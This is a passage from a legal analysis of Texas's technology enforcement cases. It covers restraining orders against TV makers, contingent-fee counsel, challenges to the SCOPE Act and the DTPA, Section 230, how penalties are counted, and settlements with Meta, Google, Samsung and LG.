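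- how the company's business in Texas is connected to the deception, for example through devices or subscriptions it sold there, advertising it aimed at Texans or data it collected from them;
- when and how Texans received the misleading statements, and whether any employee in Texas helped to write or spread them;
- any injury that the product itself caused in Texas, which would bring the case closer to *Ford*;
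- every legal theory of jurisdiction, including consent through registration if the state means to rely on it;
- a transaction, customer or injury in the county where the state is suing.

Some of this takes the state no extra work, because it already collects such facts to describe the harm. The connection to Texas is harder to plead when the company's only relevant act was publishing a general statement about safety or privacy.

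### Emergency orders against television makers

On December 15, 2025, Texas sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over automated content recognition, a technology that identifies what is on a television screen. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Paxton argued that it does this in real time, even when the picture comes from a cable box or another device plugged into the set. Dallas Express's *Texas Blocks Hisense* (2025) reported his claim that the sets capture sounds and images every 500 milliseconds and transmit the information without permission.

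The state alleged that the companies sold the information for targeted advertising and violated the privacy of nearly 20 million people in Texas households (Bloomberg Law, *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases*, 2025). Paxton gave the companies 30 days to stop or face further claims under the TDPSA.

Texas also sought restraining orders, which a judge can issue before hearing the company if an emergency threatens irreparable harm. Two days after the suits began, a judge in Comal County barred Hisense from collecting, using, disclosing or selling data about what Texans watched (Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Smart TV Firm Blocked From Tracking Users in Texas Case* (2025)).

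The other requests failed. On December 19, judges in two counties refused orders against LG and TCL after hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton's Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025). In the Samsung case, in Collin County, Judge Benjamin Smith granted an order on January 5, 2026, but vacated it the next day after discovering that the court had already scheduled a hearing. Paxton issued a press release celebrating the order the same day Smith vacated it. At the hearing on January 9, Smith refused the state's request (Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026)).

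The judges' reasons are not clear, but the outcomes may have depended on whether the company had been heard. Both orders came before the company had been able to respond, and all three refusals came after a hearing. Chinese ownership does not explain the difference by itself, since TCL is also based in China. The state did stress that ownership in its petition against Hisense, calling the company's sets "Chinese-sponsored surveillance devices". Different judges may also have interpreted the same test differently.

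At a hearing, a television maker had a good argument that there was no emergency. The National Law Review says automated content recognition had been "an open secret" in the industry for years, so it was hard for Texas to explain why the practice had to stop before a court could hear both sides. The TDPSA required the 30-day offer, but the offer made the emergency request even more awkward.

A restraining order also doesn't last long. Samsung's would have expired on January 19, 14 days after the judge granted it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas gets restraining order against Samsung after accusations of spying*. To keep a practice from resuming, the state needs either an agreement or a temporary injunction, which requires a hearing with evidence.

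| Company | Request for a restraining order | Later course of the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Hisense | Granted December 17, 2025 | Pending in May 2026 |
| TCL | Refused December 19, 2025 | Pending in May 2026 |
| LG | Refused December 19, 2025 | Dropped December 23, 2025; agreed judgment May 2026 |
| Samsung | Granted January 5, 2026; vacated January 6; refused January 9 | Ended by agreement February 26, 2026 |
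| Sony | No ruling reported | Pending in May 2026 |

Despite these defeats, Texas obtained much of what it wanted from two of the five companies within five months. Samsung agreed to stop collecting viewing data without informed consent and to add clear consent screens to its televisions (Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026)). LG accepted a similar requirement in an agreed judgment, although Texas had dropped its suit against the company months earlier (Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026)). Both companies can still collect viewing data from customers who consent, whereas Texas had asked the judges to halt the collection completely.

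Losing an emergency order therefore doesn't necessarily mean the state will lose the case, as the Discord suit later showed. But it can damage the state's credibility, particularly when the office announces a victory after the judge has already withdrawn the order.

### Private lawyers

The office often hires outside counsel for its largest technology cases, a fairly new practice under Paxton. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office's work* (2025), a joint investigation with ProPublica, found that through 2019 he had awarded only nine outside contracts, all unpaid or at hourly rates, with the most expensive capped at $500,000. Between 2015 and July 2025 his office approved 13 contingent-fee contracts, under which a firm receives a fee only if the state wins or settles. California and New York had none in that period, and Pennsylvania had one.

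The change came after seven senior advisers reported Paxton to the FBI in the fall of 2020 over suspected bribery. The Texas House later impeached him on related counts, but the Senate acquitted him, and the federal investigation produced no charges. Darren McCarty, who was to have led an antitrust suit against Google over its advertising business, was among those who left the office. On December 16, 2020, Paxton hired the Lanier Law Firm and the firm now called Keller Postman, and they filed the Google suit the same day.

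Under the contingent-fee contracts, a firm receives a percentage of the recovery or four times its hourly charges, whichever is less. The top rate the state pays under these contracts, $3,780 an hour, is four times a base rate of $945. ProPublica gives the example of Zina Bash, who had been senior counsel on Paxton's leadership team before she joined Keller Postman. Six and a half hours of her work on the Meta face-recognition case cost $24,570, compared with $641 at her old salary.

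In that case, Keller Postman's percentage fee would have been 11% of the $1.4 billion settlement, or $154 million. The firm instead billed $97 million in fees and expenses under the hourly formula, because that was the smaller amount. A second firm's work brought the total to $143 million, about a tenth of the settlement. Norton Rose Fulbright, which worked on the consumer suits against Google, could receive more than $350 million under its contracts, about a quarter of Google's $1.375 billion settlement. It had not sent its final bill by July 2025.

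Paxton told state senators that technology companies have "practically unlimited resources" that would overwhelm most legal teams. His spokesperson said the contingent-fee cases had brought in more than $2 billion and called this the best possible return on the state's investment. The firms also take on risk, since they pay the costs of a long case and receive nothing if it fails. If the dismissal of the Google location suit had stood, for instance, they might not have been paid for their work on it.

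Nobody knows what the office would have won without private lawyers, so the size of the settlements does not show that it needed them. The office employs more than 700 lawyers, and Chris Toth, a former director of the National Association of Attorneys General, argued that an office that large should be able to take on any opponent. John Cornyn, a former attorney general who was then Paxton's opponent in the Senate race, blamed the whistleblower scandal for driving good lawyers away.

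McCarty objected that a private firm's fee depends on the money in a settlement, so the firm has little financial reason to press for changes in what the defendant does. The Google cases partly support this. Forty other states settled location-tracking claims against Google for $392 million in 2022 and obtained new disclosures, limits on sharing data with advertisers and annual compliance reports. Texas settled a wider set of claims for more than three times as much, but a Google spokesperson said the Texas settlement would impose no new restrictions on the company's practices.

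The fee formula limits this incentive in very large cases. In the Meta case, Keller Postman would have earned the same $97 million for the same hours from any settlement above roughly $880 million. Above that amount, the firm had no direct financial reason to hold out for more money, and it still gained nothing from stricter terms.

Critics also question how Paxton chooses the firms. State law does not require competitive bids. The attorney general must notify the Legislature of a contingent-fee contract and certify that neither his own lawyers nor private lawyers paid by the hour can do the work. Paxton has done this in two-page letters that all cite the "scope and enormity" of the case, and legislators have no way to challenge his judgment. Florida requires bids for most such contracts and caps each payout at $50 million.

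Several of the chosen lawyers had ties to Paxton. A Norton Rose Fulbright partner who led the Google work gave Paxton's campaign $5,000 on three occasions, twice within 16 days of signing a contract. Mark Lanier gave $25,000 six months after his firm signed its contract. According to The Texas Tribune's *After whistleblowers left Texas attorney general's office* (2021), he had said his team did not take the case for "a big financial bonanza". Terry Goddard, a former Arizona attorney general, said a couple of the contracts looked like "paybacks". Without bids, the office has no competing offers to show that it chose on merit, though the donations do not prove that any firm bought its contract.

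Texas is no longer unusual in hiring private firms for this work. Nebraska, Minnesota, Kentucky, Arkansas and Utah used them to sue technology platforms in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025). Klibanoff reports that Paxton's outside counsel in the OpenAI suit include Ashley Keller of Keller Postman and Tony Buzbee, the Houston lawyer who defended Paxton in his impeachment trial.

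## Defending the laws against constitutional and statutory challenges

A company that has to defend itself in a Texas court can still argue that the law behind the suit is invalid, or that it does not cover what the company did. Trade associations usually make the first argument in federal court, before the state has enforced the law against any of their members. TikTok has made both arguments as a defendant in Travis County. The SCOPE Act has lost one important provision to these challenges, but the DTPA remains intact so far. In September 2026 a judge found that TikTok had violated the DTPA.

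### The federal suits against the SCOPE Act

Two sets of plaintiffs sued Paxton in federal court in Austin before the SCOPE Act took effect on September 1, 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, trade associations whose members include Google and Meta, sued on July 30. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a coalition of students from middle school to college age, sued on August 16 along with a 16-year-old, an Austin advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. Both sets of plaintiffs argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by restricting speech.

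On August 30, 2024, the district court agreed in part with the trade associations and blocked the duty to filter harmful content for known minors. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state that restricts speech because of its content to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. It found that the duty covered too much speech, restricted it too heavily and did not address other sources of the same harm. It also found the duty too vague and held that Section 230 overrode it.

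On February 7, 2025, in the students' case, the court blocked that duty again, along with three more provisions. The first banned targeted advertising to known minors, the second required services to try to stop advertisers from offering known minors things they cannot legally use, and the third required services with a large share of sexual material to verify users' ages. The court left in place the rule that users must register an age, because the students had not shown that this rule by itself prohibited any speech.

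The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, threw out the entire February 2025 order on July 24, 2026. The majority opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026) held that the students and their co-plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, on every issue except age verification, which a Supreme Court decision had already settled. Since the Act regulates online services and these plaintiffs only used them, they had to show a substantial risk that it would lead some service to suppress their speech.

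Their best evidence was a YouTube executive's statement that the company "may need to" be overinclusive in removing content. Douglas replied that this was weak evidence of what YouTube was likely to do. The advertising agency had stopped pursuing grants for youth campaigns, including one on school safety, but the majority regarded that as self-inflicted harm.

The trade associations did better, because the Act regulates their members directly. The Fifth Circuit affirmed the August 2024 order they had won, relying only on Section 230, so the filtering duty remains blocked. The court did not decide whether any part of the Act violates the First Amendment.

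| SCOPE Act provision | August 2024 order | February 2025 order | After the July 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful content, and keeping algorithms from undermining the filter | Blocked | Filtering duty blocked | Still blocked, by the August 2024 order only |
| No targeted ads to known minors without a parent's consent | Not blocked | Blocked | Block lifted |
| Efforts to stop ads for things unlawful for minors | Not blocked | Blocked | Block lifted |
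| Age verification where over a third of material is harmful to minors or obscene | Not blocked | Blocked | Block lifted |
| Registering users' ages | Not blocked | Not blocked | In force |
| Parental verification and tools; limits on sharing minors' data | Not blocked | Not blocked | In force |

Texas based its SCOPE Act counts against TikTok and Snap on the provisions in the last row, so these rulings did not affect them. The state can now consider adding a count on targeted advertising, but the ban may be narrower than it looks. The Act does not define "targeted advertising", and Douglas borrowed the TDPSA's definition, which covers ads based on a person's activities over time and across other platforms. An ad that a service chooses based on what a child watches on that service might fall outside that definition.

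The advertising rules could also face another challenge. A service that shows ads to minors would have the standing that the students lacked, and Douglas noted that the students might be able to fix their case. The block on the filtering duty is only preliminary. It formally benefits the two associations, but any service could use the same reasoning if Texas tried to enforce the duty against it.

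### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The block on age verification ended because of litigation over another Texas law, House Bill 1181, which required commercial pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. A federal district court blocked the law, but the Fifth Circuit lifted the block on age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024). The US Supreme Court affirmed that result in June 2025.

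The websites wanted the Supreme Court to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, but it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important state interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court reasoned that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that asking adults to prove their age burdens their rights only incidentally. The SCOPE Act's rule for services with a large share of sexual material is so similar to the age-verification law in that case that the students stopped defending the court order blocking the rule.

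This reasoning is harder to apply to a general service. Minors have no constitutional right to see material that is obscene for minors, but they do have a right to read news, listen to music and argue about politics. A state that requires proof of age for all of these activities burdens speech that is lawful for minors as well as adults, so a court could return to strict scrutiny.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas accepted that distinction on December 23, 2025, when it blocked the Texas App Store Accountability Act, which requires app stores to verify ages and obtain parents' consent, whatever the app. The court considered *Free Speech Coalition* but held that age checks on every kind of app were probably unconstitutional because the law restricted access to a "vast universe" of speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposed the statute, predicted in *Texas Judge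 Enjoins App Store Authentication Law* that the injunction would last only until the case reached the Fifth Circuit.

The injunction against Texas's app store law lasted less than six months. On June 4, 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges lifted it and said Texas would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). Their unsigned order lets Texas enforce the law during the appeal, but it is not the final decision. In a separate case over Mississippi's social media law, the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an injunction because the trial judge had not analyzed in enough detail what the law covered.

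A general-purpose service therefore has a reasonable argument against mandatory age checks but is unlikely to win with it in the Fifth Circuit. State courts may face the same question even without an age-check statute, because Texas used the DTPA to seek age verification of every Discord user, and a court order can restrict speech just as a statute can.

### Free services and the word "consumer"

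TikTok argues that people who use its app for free are not "consumers" under the DTPA, because they do not buy or lease anything, and that a free app is neither a "good" nor a "service". If the Texas courts accepted both arguments, the attorney general could no longer use his main law against most social networks or any other free service.

The state replies that it can sue without a consumer. Private plaintiffs suing over deception must be consumers, but the section that authorizes the state's suits refers to deceptive acts in "trade or commerce". In its January 2025 petition against TikTok, the Texas Attorney General's Office pleaded that the company's conduct met the DTPA's definition of those words, which includes distributing any "thing of value" and does not require the recipient to pay.

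TikTok has a better textual argument about the DTPA's list of deceptive acts. Several of the entries Texas uses most, including those on false characteristics and withheld information, refer to "goods or services", which the Act defines as things purchased or leased. But the list is only illustrative when the state sues, so Texas can rely on the general ban instead. A petition against a free service should therefore plead the general ban separately and identify any users who paid for a subscription or an extra feature.

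A Travis County judge refused to dismiss the case against TikTok in October 2025. TikTok then asked the Fifteenth Court of Appeals for mandamus, an order that makes a trial judge correct a clear error before the case ends. The appeals court declined to pause the proceedings while it considered the request, over the dissent of Chief Justice Scott Brister, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Pause During Appeal in Texas Child Safety Case* (2025). On January 8, 2026, it denied mandamus in a two-paragraph opinion.

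Accounts differ on what TikTok argued. Bracewell and Syed describe the case as a test of whether free users are consumers. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Relief in Texas Child Online Security Law Dispute* (2026) says TikTok attacked the SCOPE Act for failing to give companies fair notice of what it requires. Both could be right, since the state enforces the SCOPE Act through the DTPA. Either way, the refusal has limited value as a precedent, because a Texas court can deny mandamus without deciding the underlying legal question.

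The Texas Supreme Court had not taken up the "consumer" argument when Bracewell and Syed wrote in February 2026, and no later ruling from it is known. They call TikTok's statutory arguments "challenging", even though their firm defends technology companies.

After the trial court refused to dismiss the case, Judge Cory Liu of Travis County ruled on September 10, 2026, that TikTok had violated the DTPA, according to Reuters' *Texas judge rules TikTok misled users on child safety feature* (2026). The ruling implies that the DTPA covers free apps, contrary to TikTok's position. A higher court could settle the question on appeal from the final judgment.

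### Section 230 and a company's own conduct

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user uploads a video that encourages self-harm, for example, the service that hosts it is generally not liable for failing to take it down, because the video is the uploader's speech. Section 230 therefore offers less protection to a company whose own software writes the words.

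Under the Fifth Circuit's test, Section 230 bars a claim if the company could perform the underlying duty only by monitoring, altering or removing other people's content. The SCOPE Act's filtering duty failed this test. Texas had argued that the duty only required services to adopt a strategy, and that a service could violate it before any child was harmed. Douglas answered that this reasoning would let a state avoid Section 230 altogether by turning any barred negligence claim into a statute.

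Texas also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as the platform's own expression. Texas argued that if a feed is the company's own speech, Section 230 should not protect it, because that law covers only information from others. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit accepted similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit over harmful videos that TikTok's algorithm had promoted.

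Judge James Ho agreed with Texas in a partial dissent. He compared a platform to a library, which expresses itself by choosing books without adopting the words in them. The majority saw no contradiction in protecting the same editorial choice from both government control under the First Amendment and civil liability under Section 230. Douglas conceded that the result might look like a "get-out-of-jail free card". The tension with the Third Circuit gives the US Supreme Court a reason to take up the issue, and a decision adopting Ho's view could revive the filtering duty, unless the free-speech objections defeat it.

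A deception claim is easier to defend under the Fifth Circuit's test because it rests on a duty to describe the service truthfully, which a company can meet by correcting its description without removing any posts. This is the main legal reason for Texas to build child-safety cases around a platform's own statements, even when other users cause most of the harm.

Texas took that approach against TikTok, asking Liu in July 2026 for summary judgment on two sets of statements. The state argued that TikTok's internal moderation guidance contradicted its public policies and that a setting called Restricted Mode failed to filter sexual and violent content effectively, according to *Texas seeks summary judgment that TikTok content moderation was deceptive* (Swift, 2026).

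Liu accepted both arguments. TikTok had told users it would remove content that broke its Community Guidelines, but internally it classified some of that content as "hard to find" rather than "do not allow" and left it on the app. It had also promoted Restricted Mode as a way to keep graphic material involving drugs, alcohol, nudity and violence out of a child's feed. *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Texas showed children could still reach such material with the setting on. By Stan's account, Texas was the first state to establish TikTok's liability. Liu left penalties and other remedies for a trial, which Paxton's office expected the court to schedule in October.

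The first finding is especially useful to the state because TikTok's own labels proved it. Texas only had to persuade the judge that TikTok had promised to remove a category of content and had decided to keep part of it, not that any particular video was harmful. TikTok can still argue on appeal that the claim punishes it for leaving other people's videos online. The state would answer that TikTok was free to leave the videos up if it disclosed that it was doing so.

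A federal ruling in California shows that the way a claim is framed matters. The plaintiffs alleged that TikTok's and YouTube's tools for reporting and moderating content were defectively designed because they did not lead to removals. A magistrate judge dismissed the suit in December 2025, largely under Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to King & Spalding (2025), which represented TikTok. Texas, by contrast, objected to what TikTok had told people about its tools.

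Claims about addictive design are less settled. An endless feed or a stream of notifications can keep a teenager on an app whatever the videos contain, so a company could change these features without reviewing content. In February 2026, a California state judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims against TikTok over such features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Two days later, Kentucky's Scott Circuit Court (2026) allowed claims about TikTok's safety statements and features such as autoplay and push notifications to proceed. Both rulings came at an early stage, and neither established that TikTok had done anything wrong.

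Design claims are weaker when another user causes the harm. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the Fifth Circuit rejected a negligence suit over the site's lack of basic safety measures, brought after an adult met a minor there and sexually assaulted her. The Texas Supreme Court ruled similarly in *In re Facebook* (2021), where traffickers had contacted minors through the company's services. It dismissed the negligence and product-liability claims but allowed a claim that Facebook had knowingly benefited from trafficking. Texas brings its technology cases in state court, so *In re Facebook* is the more important precedent for them.

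These two precedents would have been a serious obstacle if Texas had pleaded only that Snapchat's friend suggestions or Discord's default settings were dangerous. Texas strengthens its case by quoting what the companies told parents about those features. Section 230 may be a problem again when the state asks for an injunction. A court can order a company to correct a statement or change a default setting without making it review messages, but an order to keep predators or harmful videos off a service would require much the same monitoring as the blocked SCOPE Act duty.

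### When "safe" is a factual claim

A company accused of deception can argue, as a last resort, that nobody should have taken its words literally. The law allows puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that a buyer cannot reasonably treat it as fact.

The Texas Supreme Court has held that even general descriptions of a product can violate the DTPA. In *Pennington v. Singleton* (1980), the seller of a used boat had described it as being in excellent condition and just like new, although part of the motor had cracked. In *Autohaus v. Aguilar* (1990), by contrast, a Dallas appeals court held that a car salesman did not violate the DTPA by calling Mercedes the best-engineered car in the world and saying that the buyer would probably have no mechanical trouble. Courts applying these cases consider how specific the statement was, whether it described the present or predicted the future,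 and whether the seller knew more than the buyer.

The state is weak on the first question, because "safe" could mean almost anything from "free of predators" to "moderated about as well as other apps". It has the advantage on the other two. A platform knows how many reports of grooming it receives and how it handles them, while a parent sees only the app store page and the company's advertising. And when a company calls its service safe, it is usually describing the service as it is now.

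The surrounding words can decide whether a company's statement counts as a promise. Bracewell and Syed quote Roblox's description of itself as "a safe, moderated place" where "kids of all ages can safely interact". Whether Roblox is moderated can be checked, and "kids of all ages" makes it harder to argue that the promise covered only teenagers. The state's petition against TikTok cites a 2022 company post titled "Mental well-being comes first on TikTok", which is closer to a statement of priorities. Texas could try to disprove it with internal documents in which employees put engagement ahead of users' health, but it would first have to persuade a court that the title was a promise.

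Texas asked Liu to rule on a promise to remove certain content and a description of a filter, which a judge could check against the company's own records. It did not ask Liu to decide whether a general promise of safety was false. No Texas court is known to have ruled on whether a platform's claim to be "safe" counts as sales talk, so Roblox may be the company that obtains such a ruling.

In a dispute over the word "safe," both sides would need evidence of how parents understand it. Texas says it does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement, but a survey showing that most parents read "safe" as a claim about strangers contacting their child would help it establish what the statement meant. Roblox could use a similar survey to show that parents expect some risk on any service where children talk to strangers.

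## Counting penalties and negotiating settlements

When Judge Liu ruled against TikTok in September 2026, he left the penalty amount for a later trial. That amount depends largely on how the court counts violations. The DTPA allows up to $10,000 per violation and CUBI up to $25,000, but neither law defines how much conduct counts as one violation. The court could count each false statement, each day it stayed up, each user who saw it or each face scan.

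### What counts as one violation

Suppose an app's settings page falsely states that the app never scans users' faces. The page stays up for 1,000 days. A million Texans read it and use the app, which scans each of their faces 100 times without consent.

| Unit | Violations | Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 1 | DTPA | $10,000 |
| Day the statement stayed up | 1,000 | DTPA | $10 million |
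| User who read it | 1 million | DTPA | $10 billion |
| Person whose face the app scanned | 1 million | CUBI | $25 billion |
| Scan | 100 million | CUBI | $2.5 trillion |

The app's conduct is the same in every row, but the first figure is too small to be a deterrent and the last exceeds Meta's market value, which WTOP (2026) put at about $1.5 trillion.

A company would argue that the DTPA forbids deceptive "acts or practices" and that publishing a sentence is one act, however many people read it. The state could answer that the company deceived each reader separately. Counting days is harder to justify under the DTPA and CUBI, because neither expressly penalizes each day a violation continues, as TRAIGA does. Under CUBI, a company could have obtained consent once from each person, which favors counting people. But the law forbids the capture itself, and each scan is arguably a new capture.

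Texas claimed in its face-recognition suit that Facebook had captured biometric information "billions of times", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Platforms to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Lawsuit* (2024). At $25,000 each, one billion captures would come to $25 trillion. No company could pay that, and Meta would have a strong objection under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Texas also said that Meta had captured the identifiers of "millions of Texans". If each person counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for two million people would be $50 billion.

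Meta's $1.4 billion settlement equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations under CUBI or 140,000 under the DTPA. Google's $1.375 billion settlement equals the maximum for 55,000 or 137,500. The parties negotiated these lump sums to end disputed claims and did not calculate them this way. The arithmetic only shows how few violations at the maximum penalty would have produced the same amounts.

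The possible number of violations still affects what a company will pay to settle. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of a $14 billion penalty has reason to pay up to $1.4 billion to avoid a trial, even before counting legal costs. At CUBI's maximum, a $14 billion penalty would require 560,000 violations, far fewer than the number of Texans whose faces the state said Meta had captured. Meta could therefore have found the settlement worthwhile even if it thought it would probably win.

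### The New Mexico verdict

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury had to decide how many violations to count in a similar case. The state had accused Meta of misleading the public about child safety and taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. After a six-week trial, the jury found for the state on both claims and set a penalty of $375 million. At New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 per violation, that implies 75,000 violations, the figure given in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

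Quartz instead reported 37,500 violations. The figures are consistent because the jury counted 37,500 violations under each of the two theories. It awarded $187.5 million on each, according to Expert Institute, so the second theory doubled the penalty.

The jury based its count on teenagers. New Mexico had proposed 208,000, which it said was Meta's own figure for monthly teen users. At $5,000 per teenager under each of the two theories, the penalty would have been about $2.1 billion, close to the roughly $2 billion the state sought. One juror, Linda Payton, told WTOP that the jury compromised on the number of teenagers affected but chose the maximum penalty for each violation. The jury's estimate was 18% of the state's, so the reduction in Meta's penalty came from the lower count.

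The verdict does not bind a Texas court, but Texas can cite it to argue for counting users rather than statements. A defendant can respond that the jury did not count all of the company's teenage users.

The doubling matters especially for Snap, which faces nine overlapping DTPA counts. If a court let a jury find one violation per affected user under each count, the maximum penalty per user would rise from $10,000 to $90,000. Snap could argue that an age rating and the four content answers it is based on are a single deception.

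Texas has about 15 times New Mexico's population, and the maximum penalty under the DTPA is twice New Mexico's. A verdict on the same terms in Texas would therefore be about $11 billion. A Texas jury could choose a much lower penalty per violation, but a company negotiating with the state has to consider the $11 billion figure.

### The Meta settlement of 2024 and the Google settlement of 2025

Meta and Texas ended the face-recognition case with an agreed final judgment, which a court in Harrison County signed on July 30, 2024, the day they submitted it. Meta had about a month to pay the first $500 million and agreed to pay $225 million a year from 2025 to 2028, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Because the payments were spread out, the $1.4 billion total was worth about $1.3 billion in 2024, assuming 5% interest.

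Meta did not admit any violation. Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent* explains that the settlement resolved all claims over Meta's collection and use of biometric data up to its effective date. The judgment also forbids Meta from violating CUBI or the DTPA in relation to biometric data, which added little to the company's obligations because both laws already applied to it.

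The settlement created a procedure for Meta to notify the attorney general's office of current or planned conduct involving biometric data. If Texas objects, the two sides have 60 days to try to resolve the matter. This could give the state an early chance to object to a new face-recognition feature, for example in Meta's glasses. The procedure also lets Meta find out how the state interprets the law before releasing a product.

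Google announced a settlement in principle with Texas in May 2025, and the attorney general's office announced the signed agreement on October 31 in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Finalizes Historic Settlement with Google* (2025). According to PPC Land, the payment covers the claims about location tracking, Incognito mode and biometric identifiers.

Google also admitted no wrongdoing. According to The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion* (2025), the company said the settlement did not require it to change any product or add any disclosure. Google said the deal settled "a raft of old claims" about product policies it had "long since changed".

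Google agreed to pay even though it had won lower-court rulings in both cases early that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025). The Texas Supreme Court could have reversed one of them, the jurisdiction ruling in the location case, and Google still faced the biometric claims, which carried a higher maximum penalty. The payment was within 2% of Meta's but covered a wider range of conduct, so the negotiators may have used the Meta settlement as a benchmark.

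Private lawyers' fees, about a tenth of the Meta settlement and possibly a quarter of Google's, reduce what the state keeps.

### Settlements in 2026

The later settlements are more varied. Samsung and LG agreed to change how they ask for consent, and neither is known to have paid Texas. The attorney general's largest settlement of the year was with Meta, this time over child safety.

On August 26, 2026, Paxton announced that Meta would pay Texas more than $1 billion. The company had just agreed to a much larger settlement with a group of states that had taken it to trial in federal court in California. Texas was not part of that lawsuit (Klibanoff, 2026), but it joined the settlement through its own consent judgment. The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* put the other states' share at $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion. About $5 billion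 of Meta's total depends on TikTok and YouTube reaching their own settlements, according to Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026).

Meta's obligations last up to ten years and are much more detailed than in 2024. According to The Kerr County Lead, the company must:

- limit teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, with pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use;
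- block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, and silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours;
- check ages more strictly, hide "like" counts, restrict beauty filters and simplify parental controls;
- submit to independent audits, with the results reported to the states.

The daily limit applies for five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, it falls to 60 minutes on each platform and lasts ten years. Teenagers need a parent's approval to loosen the default settings.

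The two-hour limit doesn't count messaging or long videos, so a teenager can stay on Instagram much longer. The restrictions also depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, which makes the age checks more important than any single time limit.

Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general criticized the national settlement for omitting protections his state had already won at trial. After the jury's verdict, a New Mexico judge had ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million and make five years of supervised changes. The changes include displaying prominent warnings about risks and blocking minors from sending or receiving nude images. The Kerr County Lead lists neither among the national settlement's main terms.

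But the New Mexico judge did not require strict age verification and left that choice to the Legislature. Texas may face the same reluctance in the Discord case, where it wants a court to order age checks for every user. A company can agree to a measure that a judge would hesitate to impose, which is one reason for a state to settle even when its case is strong.

Texas accepted much less money than a comparable verdict might have produced. Meta's payment is about a tenth of the $11 billion that New Mexico's verdict would imply if scaled to the size of Texas. In return, Texas obtained the changes immediately and avoided a trial and the risk of losing on appeal.

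### Whether the settlements changed products

Paxton called the August settlement a major step in his mission to "fundamentally change and strengthen the standards for child safety online". Critics could reply that the earlier billion-dollar settlements mostly brought in money. Which view the terms support depends on the settlement.

| Settlement | Known payment to Texas | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
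| Meta, July 2024 | $1.4 billion | Notice procedure for biometric data |
| Google, May 2025 | $1.375 billion | None, according to Google |
| Samsung, February 2026 | None | Clear consent before collecting viewing data |
| LG, May 2026 | None | Similar consent requirement |
| Meta, August 2026 | More than $1 billion | Time limits, age checks, new defaults and audits |

In the first four settlements, Texas obtained either a large payment or a direct change to a current product, but not both. The age of the conduct may explain this. Meta had shut down Tag Suggestions before Texas sued, and Google said it had already changed the policies at issue, so both companies had less left to change. Their years of past conduct had also produced many possible violations. Samsung and LG were still collecting viewing data when Texas sued, and could settle by changing a consent screen. The settlement with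 Pieces Technologies also fits this pattern, since the company paid nothing but had to explain its accuracy figures.

The timing also makes it hard to credit Texas with the changes at Meta and Google. Tag Suggestions ended before Texas sued, so the Illinois case is a more likely reason for its end. The attorney general's office nevertheless said in its 2024 announcement that it secured the settlement "to stop" Meta's practice of capturing biometric data without authorization.

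The August 2026 settlement with Meta is the best evidence that a Texas case can bring both money and changes to a product. But it is weak evidence of what the attorney general's office could have obtained alone, because the other states had taken Meta to trial and Texas accepted the terms they had negotiated. The audits should eventually show whether teenagers spend less time on the platforms, but the settlement was only about three months old in early December.

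Large payments could also change conduct by deterring other companies, but the evidence for that is limited. Meta made a profit of $12.37 billion in the first quarter of 2024, according to SecurityWeek, so the $1.4 billion settlement cost it about ten days of profit. Its shares fell less than 1% on the day of the settlement announcement and rose 5% in after-hours trading following the New Mexico verdict. Investors may have expected worse in both cases, but neither reaction suggests they saw a threat to the business. The 2026 settlement was harder to absorb, and Meta said it expected a legal expense of roughly $10 billion in a single quarter.

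### Cases without a settlement

Roblox has settled with other states but is not known to have settled with Texas. It agreed to pay Mississippi $14 million ($5 million in penalties and $9 million for digital literacy education), according to KPRC AM 950's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026). It also agreed to pay Kansas $10 million. Texas has somewhat more than ten times the population of either state, so a payment at the same rates per resident would be between about $105 million and $150 million, a fraction of what Meta and Google paid.

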